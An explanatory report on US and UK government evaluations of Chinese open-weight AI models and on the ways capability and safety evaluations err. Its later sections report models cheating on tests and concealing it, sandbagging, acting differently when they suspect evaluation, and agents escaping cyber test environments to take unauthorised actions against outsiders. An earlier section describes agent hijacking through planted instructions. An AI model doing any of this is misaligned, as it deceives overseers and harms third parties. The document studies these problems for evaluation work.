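The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so CAISI can download and test them without permission and publish the results without negotiating redactions with the developer. This is probably one reason its reports on Chinese models are the fullest public record of its methods. NIST's list of CAISI news includes several such reports since mid-2025 and none on an individual American model.

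Chinese models are a separate domain because CAISI has to judge more than whether they are dangerous. Under its published NIST mandate, the centre also assesses how capable foreign systems are, how widely people use them, how the United States stands in international competition, and whether adversaries' systems have security flaws or spread malign influence. A model can therefore be a concern even if it would not help a terrorist. For example, an American company might build an office assistant on a Chinese model that strangers can easily manipulate. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China) separately from CAISI's national security evaluations.

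### The series so far

| Published | Model | What CAISI assessed | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, adoption | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
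| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber | Well behind the frontier |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Most capable open-weight model for hacking |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gap in hacking and software engineering. It also covered adoption, because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. CAISI found that people downloaded Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 in its first month.

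Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the latest model in the series, on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights at first, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving that reason for a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), agreed that the model was strong at building exploits and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a check by a body with no product to sell is useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute provided one on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing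 attack code as the previous model, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

### How CAISI combines many tests into one score

CAISI wants to give each model a single score, but the models' results come from different tests that vary in difficulty. As RAND did in its study of biology benchmarks, CAISI borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty at the same time.

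The starting point is a large grid with a row for each model and a column for each task, recording successes and failures. In May 2026 the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI assumes that model *i* has an ability θᵢ, that task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model's chance of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of results. For the May report, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of questions wouldn't outweigh one with 50.

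CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. One unit of θ is therefore worth about 174 points. The zero point is arbitrary, and only differences between scores mean anything. Suppose a model solves a certain task 20% of the time, which gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25:

| Extra points | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Chance of solving the task |
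|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 400 | 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 460 | 14.1 | 3.53 | 78% |

The last row shows the gap CAISI (2026) measured between DeepSeek V4 Pro (800 ± 28) and GPT-5.5 (1260 ± 28). This gap makes little difference on an easy task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved such a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 99% of the time. This is why two models can look almost equal on school mathematics problems and very different on hard software tasks.

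The method is most useful when models have taken different tests. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy test and model B scores 40% on a hard one. Model C scores 50% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If all the tasks within each test are equally difficult, A is about 70 points better than C and B is about 170 points better than C. B is therefore about 100 points better than A, despite its lower percentage. CAISI also used the method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 32% on the full set of CTF-Archive hacking puzzles, after running it on only some of them.

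The method's main weakness is that it assumes each model has a single level of ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but lost clearly on hacking puzzles, and a single score can't show both results. CAISI partly addresses this by calculating a separate score for cyber. CAISI also uses the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It defends this choice by saying that the simple version predicts results well.

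The margin of ±28 points doesn't cover the possibility that different benchmarks might have given a different answer. CAISI is aware of the general problem and warns, in a publication on statistical methods written with another part of NIST, that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

### From a score to a lag in months

The simplest way to estimate how far a Chinese model lags behind American ones is to find an American model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

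CAISI also draws trend lines. It counts a model as "frontier" if it beats every earlier model from the same country, and for the GLM-5.2 report it fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines:

lag = (*U* − *C*) / *r*

Here *U* is the US trend's current level, *C* is the Chinese level, and *r* is the number of points the US trend gains each month. If *U* is 1200, *C* is 800 and *r* is 50, the lag is eight months. A 28-point error in the Chinese score would change the lag by only about half a month, but a new set of benchmarks that raised that score by 100 points would cut the lag to six months.

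DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made an even larger difference. On the tests in its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then roughly two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. The scores from the May and July reports show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | Not used |
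| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to have caught up with Opus 4.6 if an evaluator uses only the last two rows, but it appears far behind if they use only the first three. Neither choice would be cheating, but a developer who picks the benchmarks after seeing the results can easily produce a flattering answer. CAISI guarded against this by committing to its overall suite before it saw the results.

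The suite still changed between reports, which makes the lags hard to compare. GLM-5.2's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores differ by little more than two percentage points on the seven benchmarks outside hacking that CAISI used for both. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to an American model four months newer than the one it had matched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is partly because GLM-5.2 is better at hacking. But the July suite also left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored poorly, so the change of tests may explain some of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six.

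The lag also varies by subject. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. UK AISI's cyber tests gave a range of four to seven months.

A lag of eight months means that American companies released an equally capable model eight months earlier. Chinese companies may take more or less than eight months to reach today's American level, depending on how fast they improve. The lag is based on release dates, so it leaves out any stronger models that developers in either country have not released.

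### Agent hijacking

Agent hijacking occurs when an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails or documents it reads for a user. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the week's messages, and one message contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger, a badly built agent may send it. Unlike a jailbreak, agent hijacking harms a user who has asked for nothing improper.

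CAISI tests for agent hijacking with a private benchmark called HijackEval. The model works as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and the evaluators hide an attack in one of them. They then check whether the agent partly or fully carries out the attacker's task. In the 2025 tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details, all inside the simulation.

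Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents based on US frontier models. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Rates of 6% versus 0.5% and 60% versus 5% would both produce it, but a company deciding whether to use the model would view them very differently.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks across four attacker tasks and three places to hide the attack. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, it picked the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and tested it on another, so that luck in the first set would not inflate the result. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

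CAISI then used an automated system that invents, tries and improves attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This second test is more realistic, because a serious attacker wouldn't stop at published methods. However, it used only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so the ranking might change with a different task.

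### Censorship

CAISI measures censorship by asking a model questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has a known position. It then calculates the average percentage of the party's talking points that the model's answers agree with. In the 2025 report, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did.

In the later test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the DeepSeek report.

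The results are convincing evidence that some Chinese models are politically biased when used in Chinese. It is less clear whether this is a security problem for the United States. Biased answers could gradually influence people if millions relied on the model, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone changes their mind. The test also checks for only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated another government's propaganda would get a perfect score.

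### Why CAISI runs the weights itself

For these tests, CAISI downloads the weights of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls, instead of using the developers' online services. The developers therefore can't see the questions, change the model partway through or give a government tester special treatment. Other laboratories can download the same weights and try to repeat the tests.

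When CAISI runs a model independently, a mistake in the set-up could make a good model look bad, so it first reproduces some of the developer's published scores. For GLM-5.2, it used the settings that Z.ai recommends and a compressed version of the weights, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

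The approach gives CAISI deeper access to Chinese models than most outside evaluators get to American ones, including full access to the models' internals. That access should help CAISI look for backdoors, which is part of its mandate, but the GLM-5.2 report covers capability, hijacking and safeguards and includes no test for backdoors.

### Are the reports fair?

The most obvious reason to doubt CAISI's findings is that the politicians it answers to want a particular answer. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mandate also includes working to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. A reader could reasonably wonder whether its security findings are partly meant to promote American products.

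CAISI's reports are more balanced than Lutnick's summary. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May 2026 it was reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also published GLM-5.2's perfect result against known hijacking attacks, and its figures put Kimi K2 Thinking ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI would probably have left these results out if it were simply collecting bad news about Chinese models.

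The choice of comparison model can still affect readers' impressions. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs only with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model that passed its filters for quality and price. The rule is reasonable and CAISI stated it openly, but a comparison with one model shows little about the overall market.

Private benchmarks raise a similar problem, because outsiders can't check whether PortBench or HijackEval is well made or happens to suit American models. CAISI has a good reason to keep PortBench private, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. The gap doesn't depend on CAISI's private tests alone, as DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed just as clearly on CTF-Archive, which is public, and on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an outside foundation.

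The security comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report need more careful interpretation, because CAISI tested the American models for hijacking and misuse with their developers' filters switched on but added no filters to the Chinese models. Each set-up matches a way people can use that model, so the comparison is useful to someone choosing between a finished American product and a downloaded Chinese model. It is a poor guide to Z.ai's hosted service, which might have its own filters. Testing the downloaded weights also doesn't show what happens to the data that customers send to a company in China. That is a legitimate security question, but it concerns the service and would arise even if the model had no flaws.

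Others have criticised the programme for doing too little. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that US testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". The official says CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. The pace has since improved. The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each came out 31 to 36 days after the model's release, and the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the model's weights did.

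Political control may be tightening. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Some critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In reports on Chinese models, pressure to exaggerate problems seems at least as likely as pressure to mute them, because American companies benefit when their competitors look weak or unsafe.

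### Chinese evaluators

China also has its own evaluators. In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published a joint framework for managing the risks of frontier models. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and placed no model in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

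Concordia AI also runs a monitoring project that compares models from Chinese, American and European developers on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It combines a model's capability and safety performance into a single risk index, so a very capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests can rank as less risky than a weaker one that doesn't. This makes sense for closed models, but the index probably understates the risk of open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals and keep the capability. CAISI avoids this problem by reporting capability and safety performance separately.

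The Chinese work treats a model's nationality as irrelevant to its risk and covers loss of control, which CAISI's mandate doesn't name. It doesn't include a censorship test like CAISI's, which a Chinese institution could hardly publish. Its independence is also limited, because Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models and depends on government support.

Because the models are open-weight, American and Chinese evaluators could check each other's results on the same files without either government sharing secrets. They could start with CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, which are public. HijackEval would be harder because CAISI would first have to disclose the questions.

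## When do evaluations give wrong answers?

American and Chinese evaluators could give the same model the same score and both be wrong. Both might have used a prompt that didn't suit the model, or a test whose answers had leaked into the model's training data. Repeating the test would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct the score, because these faults push every run in the same direction.

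A developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards if its score is too low. A score that is too high may needlessly deny scientists and security engineers access to a useful model. Underestimating a model is usually the worse mistake, especially if its weights are released openly, because nobody can recall them.

### Why scores can be too low

Evaluations can give wrong answers when elicitation is weak. An evaluator who ran ExploitBench without Lee and Brumley's reminders would have understated GPT-5.5's ability to gain limited control by about 40%. The same reminders made Gemini 3.1 Pro do worse, so no single set-up is fair to every model.

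The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guide for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends grading every model's answers in the same way. But evaluators who want to know the most a model can do should look for the prompt and settings that suit it. A comparison between models then partly reflects how much effort the evaluators put into that search for each model.

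Too small a computing budget has a similar effect. UK AISI's token limit, for example, kept GPT-5.5 from a perfect record on the institute's longest hacking tasks. The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 2%, then 50 attempts produce at least one success 64% of the time. The 64% figure is the right one for someone writing an exploit, who can see immediately whether it works. It would exaggerate the danger from a novice in a laboratory, who might need weeks to discover that the model's advice was wrong.

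Refusals can also look like inability. In one UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, and the institute left those runs out of the score, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Suppose a model with that refusal rate succeeds in half of the runs it attempts. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 18%, and leaving them out gives 50%. If the model had attempted every run, its success rate could have been anywhere from 18% to 82%, because nobody knows how the refused runs would have gone. Evaluators can only solve this problem by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Without one, they can at least publish the refusal rate and, as OpenAI recommends, explain how they checked whether refusals had affected the result.

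Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with because a model may hold back whatever the prompt. If the capability threshold is 50%, a model that can score 55% on a 100-question test only has to deliberately miss six questions it could have answered to stay below the threshold. Failing easy questions while solving hard ones is one possible sign of sandbagging, but a model could avoid this pattern by missing only hard questions.

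By late 2025, UK AISI had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted, but that evidence is now a year old. UK AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game. One team prepared models, some of which hid their ability, and another team tried to identify the ones that did.

### Why scores can be too high

Attempts to fix weak elicitation can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 40% with every prompt. If luck affects each prompt's score independently, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 53% on average. An evaluator who reports that score overstates the model's success rate by about 13 percentage points.

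The network's guide describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the questions for choosing the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb, and on a short test they leave few questions for the final score. For example, a quarter of SecureBio's 96-question World Class Bio exam is 24 questions, and a score near 50% on 24 questions has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

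Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39% on a version with newer flaws are a possible example. If a fraction *c* of the tasks has leaked, the model solves all of those, and its true success rate on the rest is *a*, then

observed score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If the two sets were equally difficult, *a* would be 39%, and a perfect score would require *c* to be 100%, meaning the model had learned something useful about every older flaw that it couldn't otherwise have exploited. This is possible, but it seems more likely that the newer flaws are also harder. An evaluator could check by running a model trained before either set of flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, difficulty would be the better explanation.

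Cheating inflates scores in a different way, because the model gets credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes using another AI model to search the institute's hacking tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in the study tried to cheat some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, which led UK AISI to suspect that training methods matter more than ability.

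When asked, the models didn't reliably report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases it discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took that action. UK AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results. It believes no successful cheating has inflated those results, though it accepts that its methods may work less well on more capable models.

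Cheating can inflate a score substantially. In its study of four companies, METR found a cheating rate of 16% on the hardest tasks. If a model appeared to pass 50 out of 100 tasks but cheated on 16% of those passes, it would have passed only 42 legitimately.

Simulations can also be easier than the real world. GPT-6 Astra took over UK AISI's Zero Energy network in every attempt that ran to completion, but it solved only 38% of Irregular's challenges, which use real products. Reading the first result as a success rate against real targets would therefore be misleading. The comparison doesn't measure how much easier Zero Energy is, because the tasks differ in many ways.

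### What happens when a test becomes too easy?

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. The item response theory that CAISI uses shows how quickly a test loses precision. If a model answers *n* equally difficult questions, each with a chance *p* of being right, the standard error of its estimated ability is roughly

1 / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

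On CAISI's scale, where one unit of ability is worth about 174 points, a 100-question test gives:

| Score | Standard error of estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 points |
| 80% | 43 points |
| 95% | 80 points |
| 99% | 175 points |
| 100% | No upper limit |

When a model scores 99%, the standard error is more than a third of the 460-point gap that CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit.

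A saturated test also can't show that a model is safe, because the developer can no longer point to a low score. This has already happened with biology exams. A harder test makes it possible to rank models again, but it doesn't necessarily restore the safety argument, because it may demand more than an attacker needs. For example, a model that fails against a hardened research network could still break into a small company. A low score is reassuring only if the task is no harder than the step in the threat model that it represents, and models may already have passed every test of that difficulty.

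### What if a model knows it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

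The 96% figure covers only test runs, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can recognise a test. If the model considered the possibility of a test just as often during real work, doing so wouldn't help it tell the two apart.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured whether models' awareness of being tested influenced their choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that this awareness seemed to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Opus 5 in 32%. In the article, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse. This omission is serious because nobody can correct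 a result for an effect of unknown size and direction.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months.

### Does awareness change what models do?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

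peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a large effect from one added sentence. The test offered models an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

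The results are compatible, because the added sentence revealed roughly what the test was for as well as that it was a test, and knowing the purpose may be what matters. For example, a model that wrongly thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use. The Fable experiment was a few days' work on one environment, and its author calls it very tentative, so it is better evidence that such an effect exists than of how large it usually is.

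Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for tests of behaviour because it can hide the misbehaviour they are meant to detect. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs but never in real use, behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one, and otherwise misbehaves 5% of the time. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.04 × 5% = 0.2% of runs, one twenty-fifth of the rate in real use. This is a worst case, and Hsu and Arnesen's models erred in the other direction. But an evaluator who sees a rate of 0.2% can't tell which kind of model produced it.

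Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. Apollo Research's finding of no egregious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Ivanov points out, Apollo gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, according to the model's system card.

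Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5's attacks on real people, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can wrongly convince itself that its targets are fake could do the same outside a test.

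When a model knows it is being tested, its results on tests of ability are distorted much less than its results on tests of behavior. Knowing about the test doesn't enable a model to write a working exploit, and many hacking tests openly present the task as a challenge. The model can still score too low if it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), or too high if it searches for the answer key. Evaluators can check the transcripts for the second problem. Sandbagging is the greater worry, and it would become much more serious if models started doing it unprompted.

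One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI built a tool that simulates a realistic working environment for coding agents. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, were hardly better than chance at telling its simulations from real coding sessions. Newer models might do better. Evaluators can also check whether a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but the network's guide warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes did this.

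### Which checks can catch these errors?

Private tasks are the main protection against contamination. For each of its evaluations, SecureBio keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and it regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. Two random halves of one test should be equally difficult, unlike the old and new versions of ExploitBench, so a large gap would be hard to explain without contamination.

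Small leaks could still escape notice. With 200 shared tasks and 50 private ones, and scores near 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about eight points. A leak would have to raise the score by about 16 points to stand out in a single comparison. Questions put to a closed model also usually pass through its developer's servers, so a holdout set stays private only if the developer doesn't keep the questions for training. SecureBio's terms forbid firms from training on any part of its tests.

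SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests. These are distinctive sequences of characters that shouldn't appear anywhere else. Developers can search their training data for these strings and remove the files that contain them. If a model can recite one, it has almost certainly seen the test, but it may have seen the questions even if it can't, because someone might have copied them without the string or the model might not have memorised the string.

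When SecureBio runs tests for developers, it doesn't share the solutions and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't train models to pass particular tasks. But an overall score can hide large gains on the hardest questions.

Excessive compression, a software bug or the wrong text format can make a model perform badly without any obvious error. Evaluators can catch such faults by trying to reproduce the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The network's guide suggests doing this with the small exploratory set, but two to five questions can reveal only a large fault. A model that normally gets 80% right would get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, so a larger public benchmark is better. A close match shows that the set-up works about as well as the developer's, but not that either has drawn out the model's full ability. If the public questions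 have leaked into the training data, both scores will be too high.

The guide also recommends that evaluators report standard errors or confidence intervals, which matter most for small samples such as ten attempts on a cyber range. These intervals don't account for errors that shift every run's score in the same direction. For example, a hacking score of 40% ± 3 could be well below the model's real ability if the prompt was poor. Evaluators can give readers some idea of how large these errors are by showing how the score changes with different prompts, budgets and ways of counting refusals.

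Testing a model again after release can correct mistakes that a short pre-release window made unavoidable, because evaluators learn how to get more out of the model. It also lets them compare test results with the model's behavior in real use. Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's tests had misjudged six models. They could do this only because they had records of what those models did in practice, which outside evaluators seldom have. OpenAI now plans to track the difference between test results and behavior in real use.

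The guide covers automated tests of ability, mainly existing ones, and leaves out safeguard tests, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of human uplift. Much of its advice also applies to agents, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for the details. According to UK AISI, the network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance. The guide doesn't measure how much its recommendations help, so most of them are justified by the errors they are meant to prevent.

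### Can the tests themselves be dangerous?

OpenAI models left the test environment of a cyber evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated with one another over several days. An incident in UK AISI's cyber testing came to light the same month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI found no real-world harm but considered the incident serious.

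Outside testing carries its own risks. Anthropic separately disclosed four break-ins by Claude models, all of which happened in tests built by a single evaluation partner. Evaluators who run models without cyber safeguards may also be handling a more dangerous version than any customer can use.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. An evaluator testing whether a model respects limits can't rely on it to respect them during the test. UK AISI has stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and the network's guide recommends turning it off wherever it isn't essential.

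Cutting off the internet also makes some results more accurate, because models can't look up the answers. But real attackers have internet access, so an offline test may understate what a model could help them do. The model may also recognise more easily that it is being tested. A convincing simulated internet could reduce both problems, but it would be expensive to build, and evaluators would still have to check that the model couldn't escape it.

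## How are results reported, and what is withheld?

Readers can take a weak prompt, a small computing budget or a high refusal rate into account only if someone tells them about it. How much they learn depends on whether the result appears in the developer's system card, the evaluator's own report, a government's public report or only a confidential briefing.

### What each channel contains

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model. It gives useful context for outside results by presenting them alongside the developer's own tests and its reasons for releasing the model. But the developer writes the card, which usually has room for only a short summary of what each outside evaluator found.

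An evaluator's own report can give more detail than a summary about methods, access and what went wrong during testing. For example, SecureBio's report shows that the released version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request for help with evading DNA screening, but that an earlier version almost never refused. A summary of the released model could truthfully have included only the first result.

Government practice varies. UK AISI publishes results for named American models, while CAISI's recent reports are on Chinese ones.

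When results are given in a confidential or classified briefing, the public learns at most that a test took place. A confidential briefing can include the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, which the developer needs in order to fix it. A classified briefing can also draw on intelligence, but even the developer may not see the result. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office (2026) notes in a letter to the White House.

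### One model in every channel

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, shows how scattered the public record can be:

| Channel | What the public could learn about GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | SecureBio and CAISI both ran biological tests, which OpenAI reported under a joint heading for biology and chemistry |
| SecureBio's own findings | It scored 53.2% on the hardest biology exam and beat all but one expert, but refused too much of the protein-design test for a clear result |
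| UK AISI's public results | It could complete a simulated attack on a company network, but failed in most attempts |
| CAISI's public reports | It solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles and had an overall ability score of 1260 ± 28 |
| Confidential or classified briefings | Nothing |

These accounts don't contradict one another, mainly because they hardly overlap. CAISI's figures come from its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which include GPT-5.5 only for comparison and don't cover that model's knowledge of biological weapons. OpenAI's system card therefore seems to be the main public source on CAISI's biology tests of GPT-5.5, so the public has had to rely largely on OpenAI for information about the government's tests of OpenAI's own model.

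Two reports on the same benchmark can leave very different impressions. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench, while the benchmark's creators found that the model never took full control of the target program in their main test. Both results are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge the model or at least misunderstand the test.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and the research group GovAI wrote it in 2025 with an independent co-author, after consulting 23 experts. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. Its requirements fall into six groups:

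| Group | What the report should include | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the results that would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer | Whether the test represents a real step in an attack |
| Test design and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded them, and how well graders agreed | Whether the score is precise and the grading reliable |
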